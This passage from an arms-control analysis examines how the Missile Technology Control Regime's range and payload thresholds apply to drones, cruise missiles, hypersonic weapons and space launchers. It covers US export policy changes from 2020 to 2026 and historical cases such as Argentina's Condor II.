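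The first part is fairly strong for nuclear weapons. A Reaper cruises at about 370 km/h, according to sdquebec.ca, a Canadian defence industry site, so it takes about 49 minutes to cover 300 km, compared with 20 minutes for a cruise missile flying at 900 km/h. A state with only one or two bombs would be foolish to send them on something that slow if the target had working air defences. According to the Congressional Research Service, RAND, an American research institute, played down the risk of countries turning drones into cruise missiles in its 2014 and 2018 reports.

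The argument is weaker for chemical and biological weapons, because slow flight doesn't hinder an aircraft spraying an agent, just as it doesn't hinder a crop duster. The Congressional Research Service reports that some observers worry about drones being used this way.

Refusing to sell a Reaper achieves little if the same buyer can get a fighter. That is an argument about whether the control works, and it would apply equally to a dangerous drone. Comparing drones with fighters doesn't show that drones are harmless, because fighters are dangerous too. The regime's founders left fighters out partly because they saw no feasible way to control the trade, and some F-16s carry nuclear bombs for NATO.

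The second part of Ford's argument, about the market, is half right. RAND found ten countries operating Category I drones and more than 15 operating drones just below the thresholds. It attributed the spread mainly to China, Israel and the UAE, none of which is a partner in the regime. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reports that the United States had turned down Saudi and Emirati requests for large drones, and both countries bought Chinese ones. But American officials also complain of losing sales to Turkey, which has belonged to the regime since 1997 and whose best-known export drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kg. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told reporters in 2020 that buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones, to which the Category I limits do not apply. Relaxing the rule for large drones would not win back those sales.

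### The search for a speed

In *Remarks for CNS-ACA MTCR 30th Year Event*, Van Diepen (2018) recalled that more than a decade earlier the regime had rejected a similar American proposal, which would have redefined some drones out of Category I. He agreed with the rejection because he thought the change was premature.

At the regime's October 2017 meeting in Dublin, the Americans tried again by proposing a third threshold, based on speed. Any air vehicle that flew slower than 650 km/h would drop to Category II, according to Defense News. British officials played down the proposal when campaigners asked about it. According to Drone Wars (2017), one of the groups at the meeting, they said the paper was only meant to start a discussion, nobody had agreed on a speed, and the technical talks might take several years.

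The formal proposal followed in March 2018 and set the line at 800 km/h. It excluded cruise missiles whatever their speed, so it needed a definition of "cruise missile" as well as a way to measure a drone's speed, neither of which the range and payload thresholds had required. Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, explains that officials would have taken the speed from airworthiness standards, which already give an aircraft a speed that it must never exceed, or a maximum operating speed if it has a turbine engine. The figure would have assumed standard air and no wind. Exporters would have had it on file, so licensing officers would not have needed to calculate it.

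To win over doubtful partners, the Americans lowered the proposed speed threshold to 700 km/h and excluded drones specially designed for stealth. They discussed the proposal at five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries. Most of the objections remain confidential. Ford complains of "foot-dragging by some" and says that a single "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" can block a consensus. He seems to mean Russia, but he names no country.

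The line had moved from 650 to 800 to 700 km/h in under three years. The Pentagon group had derived 300 km from a map of Korea, but nobody derived the speed limit from what an attacker would need. The Americans wanted a speed that would separate the drones they wanted to sell from the cruise missiles they did not, and Ford says that 800 km/h is below the speed of every known cruise missile. Such a line works for the vehicles that exist when it is drawn. Ford had warned that any rule based on "fixed technological parameters" deteriorates with time, but the remedy was another rule of the same kind.

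### The policy of July 2020

On 24 July 2020 the United States stopped waiting and applied the speed line to its own exports. It would now treat a "carefully selected subset" of Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as if they were in Category II. The Reaper qualified, as did the Global Hawk, a large jet-powered surveillance drone.

The regime's texts and much of American practice stayed the same. Officials still reviewed each sale, with no presumption in favour of approval. They continued to refuse to export factories and production technology for Category I drones, and a buyer still needed American permission before arming an unarmed drone. Cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles and faster combat drones still faced a strong presumption of denial. At first the change was only a statement of policy, but the Commerce Department, which licenses civil and dual-use goods, wrote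 it into its licensing procedures in January 2021. The Biden administration kept it.

Ford insisted that this was "entirely consistent" with the Guidelines because they set a presumption, not a ban, and any presumption can be overcome. He compared it with the presumption of innocence, which would make criminal justice impossible if evidence could never overcome it. But a court overcomes that presumption one defendant at a time, with evidence about that defendant, whereas the United States declared the Guidelines' presumption overcome for an entire class of drones before anyone had applied to buy one. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that partners approve Category I exports only on "rare occasions", even if officials still examine each sale.

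### Hard cases for the 800 km/h line

The speed line sorts a Reaper from a Tomahawk easily enough. It does worse with vehicles that are somewhere in between. The table assumes that each can fly at least 300 km, and the speeds are approximate:

| Vehicle | Speed | Under the regime's text | US policy from July 2020 | US policy from September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | 370 km/h (cruising) | Category I | Category II | Reviewed like a fighter |
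| One-way attack drone, 50 kg warhead | Under 200 km/h | Category II | Category II | Depends on whether it counts as a missile |
| One-way attack drone, 500 kg warhead | Under 200 km/h | Category I | Category II, unless it counts as a cruise missile | Depends on whether it counts as a missile |
| Subsonic cruise missile, 500 kg payload | 900 km/h | Category I | Category I | Category I |
| Jet-powered combat drone, 500 kg payload | Over 800 km/h | Category I | Category I | Reviewed like a fighter |

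A one-way attack drone flies to its target and explodes, so it functions as a slow cruise missile. Small ones carry too little to reach Category I. A larger model with a 500 kg warhead would reach it, but would then be exempt because it flies below the speed line. It could stay in Category I only if officials classed it as a cruise missile, since the exemption excludes those. They would then be relying on a label rather than a measurement, and the seller has an obvious interest in calling it a drone.

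Cruise missiles can also be slower than Ford's remark suggests. The V-1 flying bombs that Germany fired at London in 1944 carried an 850 kg warhead at about 640 km/h, just under the lowest speed limit the Americans proposed. The V-1 had a range of only about 250 km, but a modern builder could extend that without making it faster. The proposed measurement would not help much, because a weapon built to fly once needs no airworthiness certificate. Its maximum speed would be whatever its maker declared, unless other governments could estimate it.

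The difference between a limit of 700 km/h and one of 800 km/h matters for jet-powered combat drones. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, also makes the Avenger, a jet-powered drone with a top speed of about 740 km/h. The Avenger would have stayed in Category I under the 700 km/h compromise and left it under the 800 km/h policy. Ford says that Washington no longer needed the extra margin because its own policy did not apply to cruise missiles. But the proposal to the partners did not apply to them either, so this does not explain why Washington offered the margin in 2018 or 2019 and no longer needed it in 2020.

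### The decision of September 2025

On 15 September 2025 the State Department dropped the speed test. It would now review requests for drones case by case under its general policy on conventional arms sales, much as it reviews requests for manned fighters. Stone and Catchpole report in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio approved the change. In CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), a discussion recorded nine days later, Tom Karako called the 2020 policy a "halfway house" and welcomed the new one for treating all drones as aircraft.

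The decision changed less for the Reaper than headlines suggested, because the Reaper had been free of the presumption of denial since 2020 and American officials already assessed every military drone sale under the conventional arms policy. The larger legal effect was on fast combat drones, which the 2020 policy had left subject to that presumption. For slower drones, the decision may have served mainly to tell officials to stop hesitating. In a note sent on 3 September, the department told Congress that the aim was to handle requests "more efficiently, opening new markets for the U.S." (quoted in Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*).

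The regime's texts did not change this time either, and the department said that the regime remained important to American security. Fighter exports are also restricted, and Karako pointed out that officials consider human rights and the protection of technology before they approve one. For drones, officials no longer start from the assumption that they should refuse the export.

Without a speed test, how a system is treated depends entirely on whether it is classed as a drone or a cruise missile. The Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* had argued for a similar approach, on the grounds that no adjustment of speed, range or payload would fix the mistake of including drones. Dropping the speed test avoids arguments over whether a combat drone flies at 790 or 810 km/h, but it makes one-way attack drones harder to classify.

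### The Commerce Department's rules of 2026

The State Department's decision concerned military drones. The Commerce Department rewrote its rules for civil drones twice in 2026 and kept the regime's old threshold both times.

The first rule, published in the Federal Register and effective on 20 January, removed the licence requirement for exporting commercial drones that can fly for at least 30 minutes but less than an hour to most countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. It also allowed exporters to send some longer-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close partners without an individual licence, subject to notification and reporting, if the drones cannot carry 500 kg for 300 km. Hogan Lovells' *BIS revises licensing requirements for commercial UAVs* gives the European Union, Japan and South Korea as examples of those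 partners. Commerce expected the whole rule to reduce licence applications by about 30 a year.

The second rule took effect on 13 August. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce agency responsible, raised the endurance at which national security controls begin from 30 minutes to 3 hours, and stopped using a drone's ability to fly in gusty wind as a test. Exporters can send drones below the new limit to most destinations without a licence, though not to military users in some countries. Steptoe, a law firm, explains that missile controls still apply to any drone with a range of 300 km, and are tighter for those that can also carry 500 kg that far. Some military drones under Commerce's control also became eligible for the January exception, again only if they fall below the 500 kg and 300 km line.

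Some drones that pass the endurance test will still fall under the missile controls, because a drone that can fly for just under three hours has a range below 300 km only if it averages about 100 km/h or less. Commerce also calculates endurance at sea level, whereas the MTCR calculates range at the most efficient altitude.

China has also chosen a three-hour threshold, but to tighten its controls. AFP's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026) reports that the rules, announced in October 2026, cover drones with capabilities such as three hours of continuous flight. China makes most of the world's small drones and says it wants to keep them out of foreign wars, so it has its own reasons to tighten. Still, the decision is some evidence against the claim that sellers outside the regime will supply whatever its members refuse.

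### The sales at stake

Before these changes, the United States had exported Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all of them partners. Saudi Arabia is now the largest prospective customer. It asked for more than 100 MQ-9s in the spring of 2025. Stone and Catchpole reported that the September decision cleared the way for the sale, possibly as part of a $142 billion arms package announced that May. A General Atomics spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that the company was discussing as many as 200 aircraft.

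By November 2025 the talks covered up to 130 of the newer MQ-9Bs and up to 200 jet-powered Gambit combat drones, as General Atomics' president, David Alexander, said in Breaking Defense's *Saudis could buy up to 200 CCA drones, in addition to MQ-9s*. He described the deal as still in the works. More than a year after the decision that was supposed to make it possible, neither government has announced an approval or a contract. The regime has never covered the F-35 fighter, and in September 2026 the State Department approved a possible sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia, according to Reuters' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026).

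The UAE has waited longer. Its MQ-9B purchase was once packaged with F-35s, and it stalled even after the two governments separated the deals. Alexander said in November 2025 that some conditions, which he did not specify, had just been lifted and that the offer stood. Qatar has got further. The State Department has approved a possible sale worth up to $2 billion, according to Defence Industry Europe's *United States approves potential USD 2 billion sale of MQ-9B drones*.

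So the threshold was probably not the main obstacle for these buyers, at least after 2020. Price, politics and the need to protect technology can all hold up a sale that the MTCR would allow. Reuters reported in 2025 that the United States was not supplying Ukraine with large drones because it feared Russia would capture the technology, a worry that would apply to a drone of any range.

The new policy may not cover production in Saudi Arabia, which Alexander said a deal including the Gambit would involve. Countries often build foreign fighters under licence, but the Guidelines flatly ban exports of production facilities for Category I drones. If the Gambit can carry 500 kg for 300 km, that ban would apply even if the United States treated the drone like a fighter when selling it. The United States would need to reinterpret that part of the Guidelines too, or limit what the Saudi plant could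 do.

### Why a rereading succeeded where an amendment failed

A government can reinterpret the Annex without the consensus needed to amend it, because the Guidelines leave each export decision to the exporter's "sole and sovereign judgement". The founders meant officials to use this discretion one sale at a time, but a government can also use it to decide thousands of future sales in advance.

When one government reinterprets the text, it can loosen controls more than the compromise its partners rejected would have. In the negotiations, Washington offered a limit of 700 km/h with stealthy drones excluded. After the talks failed, it adopted 800 km/h, and Ford's account of the national policy does not mention the stealth exclusion. The partners that held out for stricter terms therefore ended up with looser American ones. Because changes to the text required consensus, neither side could rewrite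 it alone, but American exports depended on how Washington interpreted it.

One government can change only so much this way. Other partners may still treat a Reaper-sized drone as Category I, American statutes that refer to the regime remain in force, and a later president can reverse the policy. Every other partner can also use the same freedom for the weapons it wants to sell. People who urged Washington to act alone admitted at the time, according to sdquebec.ca, that other countries might follow with exemptions for weapons that did more to spread nuclear arms.

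### Van Diepen's warning about missiles

In the February 2018 speech, Van Diepen was less worried about the drones themselves than about how relaxing the rule for them would affect missiles. The case for relaxing it was that large drones now did ordinary military jobs that had once needed manned aircraft. Van Diepen pointed out that the same was becoming true of ballistic and cruise missiles. China was already using large numbers of them in place of bombers, Iran was following, and American allies with no interest in nuclear weapons might soon want them too. Any change for drones, he argued, would therefore "have implications, if not set precedents," for missiles with conventional warheads.

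As Van Diepen expected, the argument about drones has been extended to missiles. In the September 2025 discussion, Karako said that neither was "that special" any more and wanted no obstacles to supplying allies with both. Representative Huizenga's bill to end the presumption of denial for allies covers missiles, and Karako noted that it had come before Congress two years in a row. In July 2026 Embree and Fein urged Congress to remove most of the regime's controls from American law.

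Policy has changed less. In a January 2025 memorandum, Biden told officials to be more flexible about Category I missiles for some countries, and the State Department described its drone decision that September as complementing the memorandum and building on the 2020 policy. But the strong presumption of denial still applies to missiles, and Congress has not passed Huizenga's bill. In the summer of 2026, Embree and Fein were still calling for the controls to be removed, which suggests that much of them remained.

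It is also hard to say how much of this the drone decisions caused. Russia's war in Ukraine and the growth of China's missile forces gave American allies good reasons to want long-range missiles, and somebody in Washington would surely have proposed selling them even if the Reaper had stayed in Category I. But the drone decisions showed supporters of such sales that a president could set aside the presumption of denial for a whole class of weapons without asking the other partners or leaving the regime.

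## Technology that range and payload do not measure

The United States loosened its rules on drones deliberately. The Category I thresholds can also become less effective without any government decision, because engineers keep improving qualities other than range and payload, such as accuracy. A missile that carries 400 kg for 290 km falls below the thresholds today, as it would have in 1987, but it may now be able to hit a particular building when the older missile could be relied on only to hit a town.

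### How accuracy replaces payload

The calculation starts from a missile's circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half its shots land. If the misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern, equally in all directions, the chance that a shot lands within a distance R of the target is

chance = 1 − 0.5^((R ÷ CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, this gives one half, as it should.

The damage also depends on how far the blast reaches. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the charge, so doubling that distance takes eight times as much explosive. If, for illustration, W kilograms of explosive wreck an ordinary building up to 4 × ∛W metres away, the distance is 40 metres for a tonne and about 15 metres for 50 kg.

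A missile that carries a tonne of explosive with a CEP of 500 metres, which is within the usual estimates for the Scud-B, has about a 0.4 per cent chance of wrecking the building it is aimed at. A missile that carries 50 kg with a CEP of 10 metres has a 78 per cent chance of wrecking the same building. An attacker would have to fire about 340 of the less accurate missiles to have the same chance of success as with one of the more accurate ones.

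The attacker could instead use a bigger warhead. This is how much explosive it would take to reach the same 78 per cent chance at different levels of accuracy:

| CEP (metres) | Explosive needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50 kg |
| 50 | 6.25 tonnes |
| 100 | 50 tonnes |
| 500 | 6,250 tonnes |

Only a nuclear weapon can supply the last amount, which is a little under half the force of the Hiroshima bomb. An inaccurate long-range missile was therefore of little military use without a nuclear warhead, but an accurate one is useful with a small load of ordinary explosive. The charge needed grows with the cube of the CEP, so making a missile ten times more accurate has the same effect as giving it a thousand times more explosive.

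The calculation somewhat overstates the lighter weapon's effectiveness. Destroying a buried bunker requires a heavy warhead that can break through concrete, however precisely it lands. Defenders can also reduce accuracy by jamming satellite navigation. If jamming raises the lighter weapon's CEP from 10 metres to 100, its chance of wrecking the building falls to 1.5 per cent.

The MTCR Annex controls accuracy only through components, and the accuracy of a complete missile has no effect on its category. The Category I standard for guidance sets, an error of 3.33 per cent of range, allows a CEP of 67 km at a range of 2,000 km. Nearly any modern guidance system meets this standard, so it does not distinguish a missile that can hit a building from one that can barely hit a city. Software that brings a guidance set to or beyond this standard is also in Category I. But exporters may treat guidance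 sets designed for missiles with ranges under 300 km as Category II if the buyer states the end use and the quantity suits it.

### Attack drones with light warheads

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian drone that flies to its target and explodes. It weighs about 200 kg, carries a warhead of about 50 kg and cruises at roughly 185 km/h. Most estimates of its range fall between 1,000 and 2,500 km. Russia began firing these drones at Ukraine in 2022 and now builds its own version.

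The drone's range is several times the range threshold, but its payload is a tenth of the 500 kg payload threshold, so the drone falls under Item 19, in Category II. Trading range for payload would not change its category, because 500 kg is more than twice the weight of the whole drone.

But the Annex's thresholds apply to one vehicle at a time, and armies use these drones in large numbers. Ten of them carry 500 kg in total. If each had a CEP of 10 metres and got past the defences, they would wreck about eight separate buildings on average, while a single 500 kg warhead would wreck one. Many do not get through, because a drone this slow takes more than five hours to fly 1,000 km and defenders can shoot it down with guns. Attackers can make up for the losses by sending more only because each drone is cheap. The Annex's definition of a complete system includes neither the price nor the number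 ordered.

The Annex also does little to control this drone's parts. Its propulsion section lists jet engines, rockets and turboprops but not piston engines, and a small piston engine drives the Shahed-136's propeller. The regime's rule on intentions would let a partner block the export of an unlisted engine only if the buyer meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Western governments have had to use sanctions instead to keep such parts from Iran and Russia.

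Russia belongs to the MTCR, but it broke none of the regime's rules by buying Iranian drones, because the Guidelines restrict what partners export, not what they import.

### Hypersonic gliders and cruise missiles

Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound, or about 1,700 metres per second. A ballistic missile also needs about that speed to fly 300 km, but hypersonic weapons differ from older missiles because they can manoeuvre at such speeds while staying fairly low. A glider rides up on a rocket, separates from it and turns as it skims through the upper atmosphere. A hypersonic cruise missile has an air-breathing engine and stays in the atmosphere throughout.

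A weapon that flies low gives defenders less warning, because ground radar cannot detect objects below the horizon. The radar can first detect an object at height h from a distance of about √(2 × Earth's radius × h), which is about 2,250 km for a ballistic missile 400 km up and about 710 km for a glider at 40 km. At 3 km per second, the glider covers that distance in four minutes. Satellites can detect the launch of either weapon, but defenders still cannot predict where a glider will come down, because it can turn.

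Speed can also replace some of the explosive. A kilogram of any material moving at 2.9 km per second has as much kinetic energy as a kilogram of TNT releases when it explodes. A glider slows down before it hits, so it delivers less, but a light warhead on a fast vehicle can still do a lot of damage.

The entries for complete systems do not mention hypersonic weapons, so officials have to fit them into the existing classes, and their choice affects the payload figure. If they class a glider as a re-entry vehicle, its whole weight counts as payload, but if they class it as a cruise missile, only the warhead and any removable equipment count. A 700 kg glider with a 200 kg warhead would be above the payload threshold as a re-entry vehicle and far below it as a cruise missile. The complete system usually belongs in Category I either way, because a rocket that can accelerate several hundred kilograms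 to 3 km per second can also throw 500 kg for 300 km.

Hypersonic cruise missiles are more likely to fall outside Category I, because they need only a small rocket booster. Published estimates give Russia's Zircon a range of about 1,000 km and a warhead of 300 to 400 kg, which would put it in Category II. A subsonic missile with the same range and payload would also be in Category II, although it is far easier to intercept. Scramjets, engines that burn fuel in air moving through them faster than sound, are in Category II as well. The American proposals on drones would have loosened controls on slow vehicles, but the regime has no rule that tightens controls on a vehicle because it is fast.

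### Small space launchers

A small space launcher can belong in Category I. Suppose a two-stage rocket can put 100 kg into orbit. Reaching orbit takes a speed of about 7,800 metres per second, and losses to gravity and drag might add another 1,500 to what the rocket must supply. If the exhaust speed is 3,000 metres per second, each stage supplies half of this total, and an empty stage weighs a tenth as much as its propellant, the rocket equation gives a launch weight of about 5.6 tonnes, which is less than a Scud-B's.

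With a 500 kg payload, the same rocket would reach about 4,650 metres per second after losses and fly more than 2,000 km. On these assumptions, a launcher would drop below the Category I threshold only if it could orbit no more than 10 to 25 kg, too little for most customers. The Electron, a rocket sold by the American company Rocket Lab, shows this trade-off between payload and speed. It puts about 300 kg into orbit, and a suborbital version carries up to 700 kg, mainly for testing hypersonic technology.

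The thresholds cover small launchers and, if anything, treat them too much like weapons. Most commercial launchers burn liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews have to fuel them shortly before launch, at a fixed pad that an enemy could find. A launcher built only for satellites also lacks the heat shield that a warhead needs to re-enter the atmosphere. Range and payload do not reflect either difference. A buyer could remove both differences, but this would take years of work that other governments might notice.

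Companies now build launchers in countries where only the state once did, so treating launchers strictly has greater drawbacks. When Brazil became the regime's chair for 2023–24, it promised to balance control of missile technology against the right to obtain it for legitimate purposes, particularly space programmes. Brockmann and Héau, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, link this promise to complaints from developing countries that export controls deny them advanced technology.

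### Designs and software that cross borders

A government can also help another country build missiles without shipping any hardware. The MTCR Annex covers this in principle, because its definition of technology includes blueprints, formulae and algorithms, as well as training and consulting. Information for developing or producing a Category I missile is also in Category I. The Annex exempts basic scientific research and anything in the public domain, and applies its controls on technology only "to the extent permitted by national legislation".

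Range and payload are awkward measures of technical information, because officials classify a design by the missile it was drawn for, but engineers can apply what they learn from it to other missiles. An engineer who can cast a large block of solid propellant without cracks can do so for a missile with a range of 250 km or 2,500 km. Category II entries for propellants, materials and guidance equipment cover some of this knowledge, and governments review its export case by case.

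Enforcement is a bigger problem than the wording, because customs officers can open a crate but will not see an email, a video call or what a visiting engineer remembers. In a message for its 35th anniversary, the MTCR listed intangible transfers among the "serious risks and challenges" its members discuss.

Software updates are especially hard to control. The range of India's BrahMos missile rose from 290 km to more than 400 km partly through new software. Export approval for an item on the MTCR's list also covers later software that corrects defects, as long as it does not otherwise improve performance. An update that adds 100 km of range would therefore need its own licence. But a licensing officer would struggle to tell such an update from a repair by looking at the file, and the seller may never submit it for review.

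### How the partners revise the Annex

Technical experts from the partner governments regularly revise the Annex, which runs to 82 pages and specifies details as small as the bore of ball bearings. Murphy (2017) reports on the regime's website that at the Dublin meeting they added rocket motors that burn gel propellant and changed the entry for satellite-navigation receivers. The current text also lists detonation engines, an experimental type that burns fuel in a series of explosions or in one continuous rotating explosion. In March 2024, the experts changed only the entry for maraging steel.

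These revisions extend the list to new ways of building a missile, but they do not change which complete missiles belong in Category I. The two main thresholds are much harder to revise than an entry for steel, because so many other entries depend on them. The Annex controls rocket stages, heat shields, ramjets and certain metal-forming machines according to whether they are usable in, or meant for, systems that meet the thresholds. Lowering the payload threshold to 50 kg would therefore widen the controls on many ordinary industrial goods as well as on drones, and any partner that sold those goods would have a reason to object.

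Even the detailed revisions are slow. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) calls this slowness one of the most frequent criticisms of the regime. The experts meet only a few times a year, and precise entries are hard to write for the many new technologies that have no agreed technical standards yet.

### The war in Ukraine

In October 2021 Russia took over the chair and hosted the regime's annual plenary in Sochi (Murphy 2021). Four months later it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, also a partner in the regime. Brockmann and colleagues found that some contacts between Russia and the Western partners then broke down completely, while other work continued.

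The partners still met in October 2022 and again in Rio de Janeiro a year later, but they could not agree on a public statement either time. In Rio they also seem to have failed to choose the next chair, according to Brockmann and Héau. The *Implementation Progress Report 2025* from the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, states that no plenary took place in 2025 because of the dispute over the chair. Nine EU countries were still waiting to join. There is no public sign of a plenary in 2026 either, so Rio is the latest one whose results are known.

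Russia has also used the consensus rule to veto new control list entries in all three export control regimes to which it belongs, according to a June 2026 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The paper's specific examples come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it is unclear how many missile entries Russia has blocked. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, SIPRI's yearbook chapter for 2025, says that the regimes were still making small updates to their lists that year, but not which of the changes, if any, were the MTCR's.

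Several EU countries stopped waiting for consensus and passed national controls on technologies that the regimes had failed to add. In September 2025 the EU put those controls on its common list. This closes gaps in Europe, but suppliers elsewhere have no duty to follow. Brockmann and colleagues had proposed letting the MTCR take some non-binding decisions by majority vote, though the partners would presumably need consensus to adopt that change.

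### Suppliers outside the regime

An up-to-date Annex would still restrain only the governments that apply it. Alberque and Wright count three countries with cruise missiles in 1987, and 23 countries and one armed group by 2021. (They must mean land-attack missiles, since many navies had anti-ship cruise missiles by 1987.) They add that more states can now make solid propellant, small jet engines and precise guidance themselves. Some of them have become exporters.

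Iran has supplied drones to Russia and missiles to the Houthi movement in Yemen. The Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation Youth Group's *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (2025) argues that the transfers to the Houthis have widened the area of conflict. North Korea has supplied Russia with ballistic missiles, and SIPRI's yearbook reports clear evidence of banned North Korean exports to Russia in 2025. The UN arms embargo on Iran came back into force the same year. Russia, now a customer of both countries, can protect them from further UN penalties by vetoing new Security Council resolutions.

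China's application to join the MTCR stalled over its past exports, and SIPRI reports that China has since lost interest in membership. It does apply its own missile export controls. Those controls may matter more than the Annex for drones like the Shahed, because China makes many of the world's small engines, motors and electronics, and Iran and Russia can assemble the drones themselves. China began restricting exports of some drone engines and other parts in 2023.

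China can also change these controls without consulting anyone. SIPRI notes that China has suddenly imposed some export controls, especially on critical minerals, and quickly withdrawn others, in both cases without a clear technical justification. It has also used such controls to retaliate in trade disputes. A trade deal might therefore end a Chinese rule that keeps engines out of attack drones.

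### The original purpose of the thresholds

A defender of the thresholds could reply that most of these changes do not matter, because the Pentagon's working group meant to stop missiles that could deliver a new nuclear state's first bomb. A Shahed cannot carry such a bomb. Greater accuracy adds little to a nuclear attack on a city, where a miss of a few kilometres hardly reduces the damage. Most gliders and nearly all space launchers are in Category I anyway. Governments have other rules for conventional weapons and could not maintain a strong presumption of denial for everything an army might find useful.

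This argument is mostly right about nuclear weapons, and it gives the partners a respectable reason for not changing either number. It is much less convincing for chemical and biological weapons, which the partners added to the regime's purpose in 1992. A drone that carries 50 kg could deliver a dangerous amount of either, and governments review its export case by case unless they have evidence of what the buyer intends.

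Better accuracy has also made the thresholds a poorer guide to what a buyer wants. A missile that carries 500 kg for 300 km could still deliver a crude nuclear weapon. But countries such as Poland and Japan now have good reasons to want such missiles for conventional warheads, so an order for them is much weaker evidence of nuclear ambitions than it was in 1987.

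## Whether the thresholds slowed the spread of missiles

A threshold can be useful for years while it erodes. In the regime's thirtieth year, Murphy (2017) wrote on its website that it had "significantly reduced the availability" of missile equipment and knowledge to proliferators. However, according to the Hudson Institute, a report for the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, written under a defence law for 2017, concluded that the regime had not achieved its core purpose.

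Verdicts like these are hard to compare because they mix up several questions. Counting the states that acquired Category I missiles is fairly easy. It is harder to tell whether the regime kept that number down, since the Cold War ended within a few years of the regime's founding. Even if the regime helped, it may have done so through embargoes and diplomacy, which might have worked as well without the 300 km and 500 kg thresholds.

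### Fewer missile states than people feared

In 1988 CIA director William Webster warned that some fifteen developing countries were working on ballistic missiles and could deploy them by the end of the century, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Threat of Ballistic Missiles in the Third World*. About a dozen countries were then considering intercontinental missiles. By 2012, Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* counted only four candidates for intercontinental missiles: North Korea, Iran, India and Pakistan, which Karp included because nobody could rule it out.

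In a 2018 survey, Spector found that the nine nuclear powers and Syria had both weapons of mass destruction and powerful missiles. Iran, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan and Yemen had powerful missiles without such weapons, as possibly did Ukraine and a few owners of ageing Scuds. Most countries had neither. Excluding the five long-established nuclear powers, about ten countries had Category I missiles, plus the doubtful cases. Karp counted about a dozen countries with Scuds in 1987, so the group has probably not grown much, though some members now have missiles with a much longer range than a Scud.

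The count rises to around 30 states when it includes ballistic missiles of every range, according to Maitre and Héau's *Current Trends in Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2020). But some of those states bought missiles below the threshold, such as the ATACMS, which flies up to 280 km and which the United States has sold to Turkey, Greece, South Korea, the UAE and Bahrain. Maitre and Héau find that transfers were substantial around the end of the Cold War but have been much rarer since 2000.

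The record on cruise missiles is much worse. Alberque and Wright counted 23 countries that had them by 2021. Much of that spread may have been below the 500 kg payload threshold. Spector could not confirm that the cruise missiles of India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel can carry that much.

Spector also lists nine successes for diplomacy built on the regime's standards. Besides the cases below, they include two Brazilian missile programmes, a Taiwanese space launcher and Libya's agreement in 2003 to give up its Category I missiles. One is doubtful. Spector says China decided in 1992 not to send M-11s to Pakistan, but Karp writes that China supplied them in 1992–93, and most American intelligence agencies reportedly came to believe the same.

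Spector concedes that outside events helped in virtually every case. New leaders took office, the Soviet Union collapsed, and many governments wanted closer ties with the West. In Spector's view, the regime let diplomats exploit these openings. How much the regime contributed depends on the details of each case.

### The Condor II

After losing the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina wanted a missile that could carry a payload of 500 kg more than 1,000 km, according to NTI. Egypt and Iraq paid for part of the work to counter Israel's Jericho-2 missile. Bowen writes that in July 1988 American intelligence learned of a plan to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each.

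Argentina could not build the Condor II without European firms, so an embargo could badly hurt the project. Some of these firms were in Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined the regime. In September 1988 the partners met in Rome and made restraining the project a priority. Bowen attributes the project's cancellation in 1990 largely to the embargo and to American pressure.

Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, had his own reasons for ending the programme. He was trying to take control of the missile from the air force, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In late August 1990 he cancelled a contract with one of the project's contractors, a few weeks after Iraq, a main customer, invaded Kuwait. By November he had officially ended the programme.

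In January 1993, after formally ending its missile program, Argentina shipped a large load of missile parts abroad through Spain, but the United States complained that important components were missing. Sources told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that hard-line air force officers were holding them back. The United States offered to sponsor Argentina's membership of the regime if it handed over everything, and Argentina joined that year. Membership gave Menem a reward to show for a fight with the air force that he had already started.

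Egypt and Iraq, the other two backers, stopped for different reasons. *Looking Back*, Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu's sceptical review of the regime's first twenty years in Arms Control Today, points out that Egypt received about $2 billion a year in American aid and had a "cold peace" with Israel. Iraq left to build its own missiles, and continued until a war and years of inspections stopped it. But Iraq had no Condors to fire in the 1991 war and had to use its unreliable modified Scuds, so if the embargo delayed the Condor by even a year or two, the delay was valuable.

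The exact position of the threshold mattered little. FAS's *Badr-2000* gives Iraq's version a range of around 1,000 km and a payload of only 350 kg, nominally below the 500 kg payload threshold. With plausible weights for its two stages, the rocket equation suggests that carrying 500 kg would cut its range by about a third, to a distance still more than twice the range threshold.

### South Africa

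In 1989 South Africa launched a rocket that flew nearly 1,500 km and was a version of Israel's Jericho-2, according to the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy*. Two years later the United States sanctioned Armscor, the South African state arms company, for importing Israeli rocket technology. It threatened to sanction Israeli firms too, and Israel promised to follow the regime's guidelines. The collaboration ended in 1992. This is about as direct an effect as the regime has had, but it required an American sanctions law and Israel's dependence on American weapons.

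South Africa then tried to keep its rocket as a satellite launcher, but gave up in 1993. According to Bowen, the official reasons were that the government wanted to join the regime, which would give it better access to sensitive technology, and that it had concluded the launcher would lose money. American officials had pressed the second point. In 1994, under further American pressure, South Africa agreed to destroy the plants and equipment for its large rockets, according to the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Gives Up Nukes and Missiles; Now Gets High-Tech Imports*.

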